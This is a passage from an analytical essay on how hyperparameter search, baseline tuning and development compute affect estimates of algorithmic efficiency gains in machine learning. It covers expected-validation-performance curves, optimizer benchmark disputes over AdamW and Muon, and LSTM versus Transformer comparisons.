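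Omi and colleagues also compared the effect of hyperparameters with that of the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data. Across a full search, scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of cases. Researchers often report an average over several seeds as a sign of care, but that leaves out the variation between settings, which is usually larger.

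More theory can partly substitute for more trials. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, start from the idea that the loss is shaped like a bowl around the best settings. The share of settings whose loss is within d of the best possible loss is then proportional to

d^(γ/2)

where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, those that really affect the loss. This says how fast random search improves. Ignoring noise from the random seed, halving the remaining gap takes twice as many trials if γ is 2 and eight times as many if γ is 6. Lourie and colleagues checked the theory with 1,024 trials each for a small language model, a fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 and an image classifier. It fitted well for the better third to half of the settings. With a fit to just 48 trials, they could put limits on the curve beyond n = 48, where the earlier method had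 stopped at about 8.

A developer in the middle of a search wants to know how much one more trial is likely to add. *Random Search Hyper-Parameter Tuning* (Navon and Bronstein, 2022) estimates this from the trials so far. For the five scores above, its formula gives an expected gain of 0.44 points from a sixth trial. That figure is an average over all possible searches, including ones that never found the 80, so it isn't the expected gain for this particular search. The plug-in distribution would put that gain at zero because it contains nothing above 80. The formula's error bound is also very loose, requiring more than five million trials to guarantee an error below one percentage point, although the actual error may be much smaller.

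### What the curves showed in published work

In 2019, Dodge and colleagues applied EVP to several published comparisons. In the simplest, they ran 50 trials each of logistic regression (an old, simple statistical method) and a CNN on sorting sentences into five levels of sentiment. The CNN's best score was 40.5%, against 39.8% for logistic regression. But with fewer than about 10 trials, logistic regression had the higher expected score. The CNN needed 16 trials to reach an expected score of 39.5%.

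Measuring the search by number of trials favors the CNN here, because each of its trials took longer. One CNN trial took 39 seconds on a graphics chip, and one logistic regression trial took 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, so all 50 logistic regression trials took about as long as two CNN trials.

The next comparison therefore used time as the budget. It covered three ways of turning words into numbers for a classifier: GloVe, ELMo left unchanged, and ELMo fine-tuned for the task. GloVe is a fixed table of word vectors, while ELMo is a pretrained language model that computes vectors from context.

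| Method | Time per trial | Best accuracy in 50 trials | Budgets at which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe only | 27 minutes | 87.6% | Under 2 hours |
| GloVe and unchanged ELMo | 1.9 hours | 91.4% | About 6 hours to 1 day |
| GloVe and fine-tuned ELMo | 4.5 hours | 92.2% | Larger budgets, such as 10 days |

An earlier paper had concluded that leaving ELMo unchanged was the better choice. On these curves that holds for the middle range of budgets, and a researcher with ten days would reach the opposite conclusion. (The fine-tuning trials ran on a different chip, so the boundaries are approximate.)

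Readers can also use the curve to estimate how much searching it would take to match a published score. Dodge and colleagues did this on a dataset called SciTail for four models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest baseline matched its published score after 2 trials on average, while DGEM, the model proposed by the dataset's creators, took 20. Each DGEM trial also took more than seven times as long, so matching its score took about 5.6 hours of training, compared with under 5 minutes for the baseline. With larger budgets, all four models scored well above their published results, and their ranking changed with the budget.

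BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage of text, needed the most compute. Its expected score matched the published one only after 55 trials, which Dodge and colleagues put at 18 GPU-days. (The training time in their appendix, 31,617 seconds per trial, would make it 20.) If each trial uses as much compute as the final run, the development multiplier is 55.

The figure of 55 trials is an estimate for a newcomer who knows only the search ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose, which were guesses at what was reasonable. It doesn't estimate how many trials BiDAF's developers ran. The original paper doesn't describe its tuning, and Dodge and colleagues suspect that the developers tuned by hand. Someone with good intuition may have needed far fewer trials.

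Readers can interpret some comparisons from the search budgets alone, without a full curve. If a method with a small budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning of the winner won't change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the budget could be the reason. Dodge and colleagues therefore made the number of trials and the search ranges part of a reporting checklist.

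### The price of reaching a score

EVP gives the expected score at a fixed budget, while efficiency estimates like Hernandez and Brown's give the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a guide to testing optimization algorithms, describe these as two cuts through the same graph, a vertical line at one budget or a horizontal line at one score. They prefer the horizontal cut because it gives ratios with a plain meaning. One can say that an algorithm is ten times faster, but nobody knows how much harder it is to halve an error.

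For random search, the horizontal cut needs only two numbers. Let p be the share of trials that reach the target score, and let C be the compute for one trial. On average it takes 1/p trials to get the first success, so

expected compute = C / p

Two of the five scores above meet a target of 75, so p = 0.4 and the expected search takes 2.5 trials. This is slightly more than the n = 2 at which the EVP curve reaches 75, because the curve shows the average best score from n trials, not the average number of trials needed for a success. The average number of trials is the right quantity for estimating compute.

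An average can hide a lot of bad luck, so a developer may prefer to budget for a chosen probability of success, q. The chance that R trials all fail is (1 − p)^R. Setting this equal to 1 − q and solving for R gives

R = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

*Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) uses the same formula for a quantum device that often needs many attempts to find the best solution.

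Suppose a new recipe reaches the target score with 1 unit of compute, but only 5% of the settings in its search range work. The old recipe takes 4 units, and half of its settings work. The last three rows of the table round the number of trials up to a whole number.

| | New recipe | Old recipe | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for one successful run | 1 | 4 | 4× |
| Expected compute including search | 20 | 8 | 0.4× |
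| Compute for a 50% chance of success | 14 | 4 | 0.29× |
| Compute for a 90% chance | 45 | 16 | 0.36× |
| Compute for a 95% chance | 59 | 20 | 0.34× |

Measured by final runs, the new recipe is four times as efficient. Once the search counts, it takes two and a half times as much compute as the old one. In general,

gain including search = (C_old / C_new) × (p_new / p_old)

The first factor is the ordinary fixed-score efficiency gain, and the second corrects for how hard each recipe is to tune. If all development compute goes to trials as large as the final run, the expected development multiplier is 1/p, which here is 20 for the new recipe and 2 for the old one. The new recipe would need less total compute than the old one if more than 12.5% of its settings worked.

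The correction applies to someone who has to search from scratch. A developer who can reuse the settings runs the search only once, as in the break-even rule for architecture searches. After the first success, each further run takes 1 unit with the new recipe and 4 with the old one. Both recipes have used a total of 24 units after five runs, and from then on the new recipe uses less.

Optimizers show the same trade-off between best-case performance and ease of tuning. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) describes two imaginary optimizers, one that performs best but only in a narrow range of settings, and another that performs slightly worse but works almost anywhere. A comparison of best scores favors the first, even though a user with few trials should choose the second. In the paper's tests on nine real tasks, the most reliable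 choice was Adam, a widely used optimizer, with only its learning rate tuned. Tuning more of its settings became more useful as the number of trials grew.

The formula C / p assumes that failed trials use as much compute as successful ones. If they don't, the expected compute is

(1 − p) / p × C_fail + C_success

*Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) gives a version of this based on counts of observed successes and failures. It shows how much compute early stopping could save. The new recipe fails 19 times on average before it succeeds. If the developer could recognize each failure after a tenth of the run, the new recipe's expected compute would fall from 20 to 2.9 units. That is less than the old recipe would need even if its failures were also stopped at a tenth (4.4 units). In practice some runs that start slowly would turn out well, so the saving would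 be smaller.

A short search gives a poor estimate of p, the probability that a trial reaches the target. If 1 trial in 20 reaches it, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.13% to 25%. The expected number of trials needed to reach the target could then be anywhere from 4 to nearly 800. If no trial reaches the target, the search gives only a lower limit on the compute needed. Estimates are worst for demanding targets, because few settings reach them. A fixed-score gain that includes search therefore depends even more on the choice of target score than one based on final runs.

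### Where the method stops working

Everything so far requires independent trials, but in much real tuning each trial depends on earlier results. People who tune by hand look at the last result before choosing the next setting. Bayesian optimization, a common automated method, chooses the next setting using a statistical model of earlier results. In autoresearch, described earlier, each experiment starts from the best code found so far.

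Applying the EVP formula to an adaptive search makes the search look much quicker than it was. Suppose a search climbs steadily from a score of 60 to 80 over 50 trials, reaching about 62 after five. The formula ignores the order of the trials and treats any five of them as a typical five-trial search, so it gives about 77. An accurate curve would require repeating the whole search many times, which S and colleagues consider practically infeasible. A developer can still plot the best score so far against the compute used, but a plot of one search is weak evidence of what another would find.

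Some search methods need only small changes to make their trials independent. Hyperband, a relative of successive halving, stops weak trials by comparing them with others. Lourie and colleagues point out that the trials become independent again if developers fix the stopping thresholds in advance. Benchmarks that use random search can also break the assumption that all trials come from the same distribution. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a large comparison of optimizers, the biggest budget added 25 trials from ranges that the researchers had narrowed around the best earlier results, so those trials come from a different distribution than the earlier ones.

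The search range is a harder problem, because p depends on it. For the CNN in the sentiment comparison, Dodge and colleagues drew learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1, a span of five powers of ten. If the good rates cover half of one power of ten, p is 0.1 and the expected search takes ten trials. A researcher who already knows roughly where the good rates are can search a single power of ten, which raises p to 0.5 and cuts the expected search to two trials. The model is no easier to tune in the second case, because the two trials leave out the searching that someone else did earlier.

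In the extreme case, a developer sets the learning rate and batch size with a published formula such as Step Law. An EVP curve could then show a good score at n = 1 while leaving out all the compute used to derive the formula. Older methods tend to benefit most from such uncounted work, since researchers have had years to find good settings for them. Even the sentiment comparison relied on ranges from earlier studies of both models.

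S and colleagues respond by making the range part of the method. They define an optimizer as an update rule together with a distribution from which users should draw its settings, and they want the inventors of new optimizers to publish both. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* similarly suggests that Adam with only its learning rate tuned and Adam with everything tuned are in effect different optimizers. Such definitions make comparisons well defined, but they still don't count the work of finding the distribution. Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is a simple way to make such comparisons fair, and ask only that researchers report what they did.

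A validation curve also can't show whether a longer search has made performance on new data worse. The expected best of n never falls as n grows, but a long search may find settings that happen to suit the validation examples and do worse elsewhere. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical data in tables, checks for this by flagging datasets on which searching beyond 25 settings raised the validation score but lowered the test score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) raises the possibility that adaptive searches are more prone to this problem because they reuse earlier results, but it tested only random search. *TabBioMed* also gives each model the same amount of time and notes that this doesn't make the searches equally thorough, because some models complete far fewer trials. A report should therefore give both the number of trials and the compute.

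Developers of the largest models usually have no distribution to report, because they search on small models and then train the large one once. From that single score, a reader can infer only that p probably isn't tiny. Lourie and colleagues write that extensive search becomes impossible at scale, and the language model in their own test had only 33 million parameters.

A frontier developer can report the compute for the search on small models, S, plus the compute for the large run and any failed attempts at it. A curve for the small models would show whether their scores had stopped improving with more search, but not how close the settings copied to the large model came to its best ones, which nobody can check without training that model again.

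## What happens to measured gains when the old baseline is tuned as carefully?

Researchers who propose a new training method usually tune it themselves. They have less reason to tune the older method they compare it with, and they often run that baseline with settings copied from an earlier paper. Those settings may have suited the earlier paper's model and data but not the new experiment. The measured efficiency gain is then a product of two factors:

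measured gain = (C_tuned / C_new) × (C_copied / C_tuned)

The new method needs compute C_new to reach a given score. The old method needs C_copied with the copied settings and C_tuned with good ones. The measured gain, C_copied/C_new, is the gain between two well-tuned methods, C_tuned/C_new, multiplied by the tuning gap, C_copied/C_tuned. If the true gain is 1.2 and the copied settings double the old method's compute, the measured gain is 2.4.

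Small tuning errors can create a large gap in measured compute efficiency because a language model's loss falls very slowly as compute rises. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that loss falls as slowly as C^−0.05, where C is compute. At that rate, a baseline whose loss is 2% too high would need about 1.5 times as much compute (1.02²⁰) to catch up.

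Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, compared two versions of the Muon optimizer, one with ordinary weight decay and a newer one with scaled weight decay. When both used the same learning rate and weight decay, the older version needed 1.52 times as much compute as the newer one. After Xin tuned the two settings separately for each version, the ratio fell to 1.03. The models were tiny, with 1.9 to 15 million active parameters. The share of the advantage that remained after tuning rose from about 10% to 21% as model size increased, so tuning may account for less of the gain in larger models.

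### Retuning AdamW

AdamW is the usual baseline optimizer for language models. An optimizer uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. AdamW rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. Newer matrix-based optimizers, such as Muon and Soap, treat a layer's parameters as a grid and rescale the gradient for the whole grid together.

By 2025, developers of ten newer optimizers had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times over AdamW, most often 2 times. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these claims rested on a badly tuned AdamW. Several of the developers' papers had used the training recipe that OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.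 A new optimizer that was no better than AdamW could therefore have looked twice as efficient.

Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives by the same procedure, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The main runs used 1 to 8 times the "Chinchilla" amount of data. That amount, about 20 tokens per parameter, comes from a 2022 study of how to get the lowest loss from a given compute budget.

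In the first of three tuning phases, the team started near the settings in each optimizer's original paper and changed one hyperparameter at a time. AdamW had eight, including learning rate, weight decay, warm-up and batch size. The team tried a range of values for each, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change met that threshold. They did this for six combinations of model size and data. For one 130-million-parameter model trained with AdamW, a longer warm-up lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch then lowered it to 3.263. If loss falls as C^−0.05, where C is training compute, those two changes lowered the loss as much as about 24% more compute would.

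Sweeps that thorough would have taken too much compute on larger runs, so the second phase, which covered six more combinations, retuned only the hyperparameters that had mattered and whose best values had shifted with model size or data. There were four of these for AdamW and one, the learning rate, for Muon.

In the third phase, they fitted a formula to the best settings from all 12 combinations and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. To check the formula, they ran a full sweep for AdamW at that size, and the formula's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

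Changing one setting at a time can still miss a better combination that requires changing two settings together. Learning rate and weight decay, which Xin tuned jointly, are a likely example.

Wen and colleagues measured speedups by fitting a curve of AdamW's loss against training tokens for each model size. They used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, then divided that by the number the other optimizer had used. The table compares some of the original claims with the speedups they measured.

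| Optimizer | Developers' claim | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2× | No significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters |
| Mars | 2× | Under 1.2× on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average |
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× up to 0.5 billion parameters, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4× | About 1.3× up to 0.5 billion parameters, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |

No optimizer's measured gain exceeded 1.4× at any size. The gain claimed for Soap was closest to the measured one, and Soap's developers were among the few who had run a separate sweep for their baseline.

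These speedups are measured in tokens, but matrix-based optimizers also do more arithmetic per step, under 10% more with efficient code according to earlier papers. At 1.2 billion parameters, the saving in compute could therefore be anywhere between almost nothing and 1.1×. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs with AdamW and Muon and extrapolated them to 7 billion parameters, where they predict Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

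Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair either, because their best settings differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion. An optimizer that leads halfway through a run may still finish behind another, because developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as they do. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

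Even a tuned baseline can mislead if another part of the experiment has a flaw. Sophia's developers had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would have been with full shuffling.

### A second benchmark with different winners

A similar benchmark from about the same time ranked the optimizers differently. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU-hours. At the largest model size, 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and Mars, which both build on AdamW, performed best. Wen and colleagues had found Mars slower than Muon and Soap.

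| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best optimizers | Muon, Soap, Kron | AdEMAMix, Mars |
| Largest model | 1.2 billion parameters | 720 million parameters |
| Batch size for the smallest models | At least 400,000 tokens | 16,000 to 262,000 tokens |
| Learning rates for models of 520 to 720 million parameters | 0.004 to 0.008 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and Mars both reduce noise, so small batches should favor them. This might explain AdEMAMix's success, though Wen and colleagues did not test that optimizer. The explanation does not fit Mars, which did poorly in Semenov and colleagues' smallest batches and improved greatly in larger ones. Semenov and colleagues also trained their 720-million-parameter models with batches of a million tokens, well within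 the range that Wen and colleagues consider large.

Tuning is a better explanation for the larger models. Semenov and colleagues reused many settings from smaller models, and Wen and colleagues point out that the resulting learning rates were several times lower than the best ones in their own sweeps. Semenov and colleagues' data support this. When they tried five learning rates on a 124-million-parameter model, Soap and their version of Muon both did best at 0.002, the highest rate tested. An even higher rate might have worked better, so the matrix-based optimizers were probably undertuned. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon a separate learning rate for the parameters that represent words, which improved its results.

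The two groups agree that copied settings can determine which optimizer performs better. Semenov and colleagues reran the comparison between Soap and AdamW at 583 million parameters. The original Soap experiments had used a popular codebase with very low weight decay, a learning rate that fell only to 10% of its peak, and an extra term in the loss. With weight decay of 0.1, a final rate of 1% of the peak and no extra term, AdamW beat Soap. Soap's developers had run a sweep for their baseline, but it covered only some settings and left the others at their defaults.

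### Does the gain disappear in larger models?

If Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow, it matters little for frontier training. Qiu and colleagues suspected that the shrinkage was also a tuning problem, this time with the new optimizers. Researchers had derived some rules for adjusting the settings of matrix-based optimizers as models grow, but they had studied such rules much less than those for Adam.

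Qiu and colleagues adapted μP, described earlier, to a wide range of these optimizers and made weight decay inversely proportional to the network's width. With these rules, Muon, Soap and the related optimizer Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings were not scaled, the advantage vanished quickly as the models grew.

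That result doesn't show that Wen and colleagues' 1.1× was wrong, because they did scale their settings, using a formula to predict new ones for each model size. But at 1.2 billion parameters, they checked the formula with a full sweep only for AdamW, the baseline. If the formula was less accurate for Muon, Muon's true gain at that size is larger than 1.1×.

Studies from 2026 mostly find that matrix-based optimizers keep an advantage, but they disagree about its size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) uses the same AdamW baseline as Wen and colleagues and again finds about 1.1× for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. MuonH, the variant mentioned earlier, reached 1.2× to 1.3×, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. The researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs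 by hand, so some of that difference could come from tuning.

*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that Muon reached a fixed loss with 1.55 times less compute than AdamW (interval 1.49 to 1.63), which is above the 1.4× ceiling that Wen and colleagues found. The interval comes from repeatedly resampling the paper's best runs and refitting the curve, so it covers noise in the fit but not the possibility that one optimizer had worse settings than the other.

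The largest of these tests is Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active, on one to three trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW and kept working well as the batches grew, while AdamW got worse. This counts against the prediction that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters, although the large batches favored Muon. Even the standard batch held 25 million tokens, nearly 50 times the batch that Wen and colleagues chose for AdamW on a small model.

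Khona and colleagues did not tune each optimizer separately at that scale. To save compute, they matched the average update size across optimizers so that all could use the same learning rate. They also set weight decay to 0.1 throughout. Qiu and colleagues consider matching update sizes the wrong way to scale Muon's learning rate with width, and the sweeps by Wen and colleagues suggest that no single weight decay suits every optimizer. Muon's advantage in large models is fairly well supported, but nobody has measured how large it is against a baseline tuned at that scale.

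Too little tuning can hurt the new method more than the old one. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a benchmark on small language and vision models, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal training data. But by the paper's measure, a single setting drawn at random from a fixed list would fall short of the best result by an average of 13.7% with Muon and 7.5% with AdamW. AdamW also did better on the language models when the two were compared by training time instead of data, because the standard Muon code spent more than half of that time on the optimizer's own calculations.

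### Two earlier cases

Weak baselines were a problem long before Muon. In 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom ran a large automatic hyperparameter search for the LSTM and for several newer language-model designs that had reportedly surpassed it. With all of them tuned, the standard LSTM did better than the newer designs.

The second case is training with very large batches, which lets developers spread a run over more chips and finish sooner. One group had introduced two optimizers for this, LARS for image classifiers and LAMB for the language model BERT, and claimed that Adam could not match LAMB once batches exceeded 16,384 examples. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) tuned Adam's learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and two other settings separately for each stage of BERT's training. They then compared the finished models' scores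 on a question-answering test with the published scores for LAMB.

| Batch size | Training steps | LAMB | Tuned Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |

Tuning probably explains only part of the improvement. The older Adam results came from BERT's public code, which had two mistakes: it left out a standard correction that keeps Adam's first steps from being too large, and its learning rate dropped suddenly at the end of the warm-up. More than 3,000 copies of the code on GitHub contained the second mistake. An old method can therefore look weak because people copied an error along with its settings.

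Nado and colleagues also matched LARS on ImageNet with Nesterov momentum, a much older method. With batches of 32,768 images and a limit of 2,512 steps, both optimizers had a median accuracy of 75.97% over 50 runs. Matching LARS took a long series of searches. They first had to find several tricks in the public LARS code, such as leaving certain parameters out of weight decay, and apply them to the baseline. With a looser limit of 6,000 steps, several optimizers passed the benchmark's target of 75.9% with little tuning, so the effort a baseline needs depends on how tight the step limit is.

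### AlexNet's learning-rate schedule

For their 44-fold estimate, Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet on its original schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs, but gave every other network a smoother schedule. They had first used step-like cuts for the other networks too, and many of those reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, when the rate first dropped. The smoother schedule often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold.

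To show how much this could matter, the last column of the table gives the gain over AlexNet if a network had reached the target at epoch 31. The column is only an illustration, because Hernandez and Brown don't say which networks behaved this way.

| Network | Year | Epochs with smooth schedule | Published gain | Gain at 31 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 4.3× | 1.1× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 11× | 3.9× |
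| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 21× | 16× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 25× | 16× |

The 44-fold figure would stay the same because it is for EfficientNet-b0, whose developers supplied the number of epochs. But GoogLeNet would have brought almost no gain in 2014, and most of the improvement would have come from 2017 on.

A smooth schedule might have helped AlexNet less than it helped the other networks. The target is the accuracy AlexNet had at the end of its 90 epochs, and smoothing made no meaningful difference to the other networks' final accuracy. A shorter schedule is more promising because AlexNet had nearly reached the target by epoch 62, just after the second cut in its learning rate. Earlier cuts might have brought it there sooner.

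Hernandez and Brown think that, if anything, differences in tuning led them to underestimate progress, because AlexNet was the only network heavily optimized for AlexNet's level of accuracy. Later developers tuned their networks for the best final accuracy, which was usually much higher. In this comparison, those networks pass the target early in a 90-epoch run, while the learning rate is still high. Tuning them for AlexNet's score could only raise their gains. An experiment with ResNet-50 supports this argument, since shrinking the network to a size better suited to the target made it 2.1 times as efficient. ShuffleNet v2 and EfficientNet-b0, however, already seemed to be about the right size.

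Their other reply is that the AlexNet code they used probably set the starting parameters better than the original did. The baseline would then already include some later knowledge, which would make the measured gain smaller.

Both points are reasonable, but Hernandez and Brown did not measure how much tuning would improve AlexNet. Its developers had been aiming for accuracy, and tuning it to reach the same accuracy with as little compute as possible could only lower the gain. Measuring the improvement would take little compute today. A hundred full AlexNet runs would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a quarter of the compute for training a single billion-parameter language model on 20 billion tokens.

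### The LSTM behind the gains in language models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared old and new language-model designs by experiment and tuned them more evenly. The researchers ran the same learning-rate sweep for the modern Transformer, an older-style Transformer and the LSTM. At each of 11 model sizes, they tried eight learning rates, using 5% of the Chinchilla amount of data per trial. They estimated the best rate at each size from a curve through the results, then fitted a formula across sizes. Since the main runs used twice the Chinchilla amount, each sweep took about a fifth as much compute as the corresponding main run.

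The learning rates chosen in these short trials may still have been too high for the full runs. Each trial used only a fortieth of the data in the main run, and Zhou and colleagues found that with a fixed batch size, the best learning rate more than halves when the data grows tenfold. Any error could also differ between designs.

Other settings for the modern Transformer came from a 2024 paper and a 2025 university course, while most of those for the LSTM came from the 2017 study by Melis and colleagues. The team checked two of the LSTM settings. Two layers did worse than one. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent overfitting, also made results worse. The dropout that Melis and colleagues recommended raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. The team did not sweep the remaining settings. One that might matter is how far back the LSTM can learn from. Its training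 passed error signals back through at most 32 tokens, while the Transformer trained on stretches of 128.

Combining separate ablations can also exaggerate progress, even when each one is done carefully. To estimate the value of a single innovation, the study's researchers put the older component back into a modern Transformer and measured the loss of efficiency. But the rest of the recipe had developed around the newer component. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 gives a gain of 3.55×. When the researchers reverted all four at once and chose a new learning rate, the gain was only 1.33×. They suggest that an older component can do worse in a modern model than it did alongside other components from its own time.

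For the LSTM, the main concern is how it performs at larger scales. The team assumed no model could get below a loss of 1.9 and fitted how the loss above that floor falls with compute, C. It fell as C^−0.093 for the Transformer and as C^−0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The measured gain was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 and including the other innovations gives a total gain of 3,360×.

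If the LSTM's settings were a little worse than the Transformer's at every size, better tuning would lower these gains by a similar factor throughout. If the LSTM's settings instead got worse as it grew, as unscaled settings did for Muon in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, its curve would be too flat, and the error in the extrapolation would grow with every tenfold increase in compute. When the researchers made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP the same, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

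A little mistuning could produce an error of that size. The lower figure, 485×, corresponds to an LSTM whose loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP is about 0.04 lower than the fitted curve. Wen and colleagues lowered loss by nearly as much, 0.035, by adjusting AdamW's warm-up and batch size on one small model. The researchers who trained the LSTM acknowledge that more extensive sweeps might improve how it scales, and note that the field took years to work out how to scale Transformers well. Their finding of modest gains at small scale is much more reliable than the 3,360× figure, because better tuning of the LSTM would only shrink those gains.

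## Does leaving out the search overstate or understate progress?

Efficiency estimates that count only final runs overstate progress if the development multiplier, M (total compute divided by final-run compute), is higher for the newer method than for the older one, and understate it if M is lower.

Let F be the compute of the final run. Total compute, including experiments and failed runs, is then M × F. The measured gain is F_old / F_new, so the gain in total compute is

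(M_old × F_old) / (M_new × F_new) = measured gain × (M_old / M_new)

If M is the same for both methods, it cancels, however large it is. A company that always uses nine-tenths of its compute for experiments has an M of 10, and the total compute it needs for a given score still falls exactly as fast as its final-run compute. (M covers all development. A correction for search alone would use only the search part, which developers rarely report.)

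Suppose the final-run compute needed to reach a given score falls ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. The table shows the gain in total compute for different values of M.

| M, older method | M, newer method | Total gain over two years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 9× | 3× |
| 5.6 | 5.6 | 9× | 3× |
| 1.7 | 5.6 | 2.7× | 1.65× |
| 5.6 | 1.7 | 30× | 5.4× |
| 1.7 | 15.3 | 1× | 1× |

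The values 1.7 and 5.6 come from the GPU-hours for the earlier OLMo models and Olmo 3. The third row only illustrates how much such a change could matter, because the ninefold gain is hypothetical and the two projects had different aims. Olmo 3 includes models that reason at length, and neither team was trying to reach a set score with as little compute as possible.

The result depends somewhat on how compute is counted. If experiments in both projects used chips half as efficiently as the final runs did, M in FLOP would have risen from 1.35 to 3.3, and the ninefold gain would shrink to 3.7-fold (1.9 times a year).

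The choice of projects matters more. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that architecture design and hyperparameter tuning took 71% of the compute for Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. The final models took less than 4%, so M is above 25. If Moshi replaced the earlier OLMo models as the older project, the ninefold gain would grow to more than 40-fold. LISA, the sentence-analysis model from before 2019, had an M of about 2,000 because its final run took only 120 GPU-hours. Differences in size and purpose between projects can therefore easily hide any general trend in M.

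### How much the correction matters

A change in M affects the yearly rate less when it is spread over a longer period. If M grows by a factor c over t years, the yearly gain falls by a factor of c^(1/t). If M rose from 1.5 to 10, about the full range among the language-model developers described earlier, the estimate of nearly 3 times a year for 2012 to 2023 would fall to about 2.5. MIRI's estimate covers only about two years, so the same rise in M would lower it from 60 times a year to 23. MIRI's alternative estimate, from the median slope, would fall from 16 to 6. Nobody knows whether M rose that much in either period.

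M can also rise without anyone running more experiments. Let D be the development compute. If the final run gets cheaper while D stays the same, total compute can never fall below D, so the total gain can't exceed

(F_old + D) / D = M_old / (M_old − 1)

That limit is 2.4 if M_old is 1.7, and only 1.2 if M_old is 5.6. In practice, a better method usually reduces the compute used for experiments too, because most of them are training runs. If the compute for every run falls by the same factor, M doesn't change.

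But developers may use the savings to run more experiments. In 2026, Morrison and colleagues predicted that M would keep rising as developers add training stages, each with its own experiments. They also said AI systems that automate research could raise it further. The Olmo 3 figures fit the first prediction, since M was 3.2 for pretraining alone and 5.6 for all stages together.

Large experiments may also be hard to replace with small ones. In Epoch AI's February newsletter, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. If developers have to test ideas at close to full size, development compute will grow along with the size of the final run.

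A fixed-score gain should include only the search needed to reach that score, but a project's actual M also reflects the experiments developers usually run to get the highest score they can. Someone who wanted only to match an older model could stop much sooner. Newer projects probably do more of this extra search, since they aim well above the old score, so using their actual M would make the correction too large. The expected search compute C / p, described earlier, avoids this problem because p is the chance that a trial reaches the chosen score. But calculating it requires a set of independent trials, which developers of large models rarely have.

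### When methods become easier to tune

M falls when a newer method needs fewer trials. Hernandez and Brown cite a 14-fold reduction from batch normalization in the compute needed to match Inception, a Google image classifier. If batch normalization also halved M by making models easier to tune, total compute would fall 28-fold.

M can't fall below 1, so the total gain is at most M_old times the measured gain. If M_old is 1.7, an estimate based on final runs can understate the total gain by a factor of at most 1.7, but there is no such limit on how much it can overstate it.

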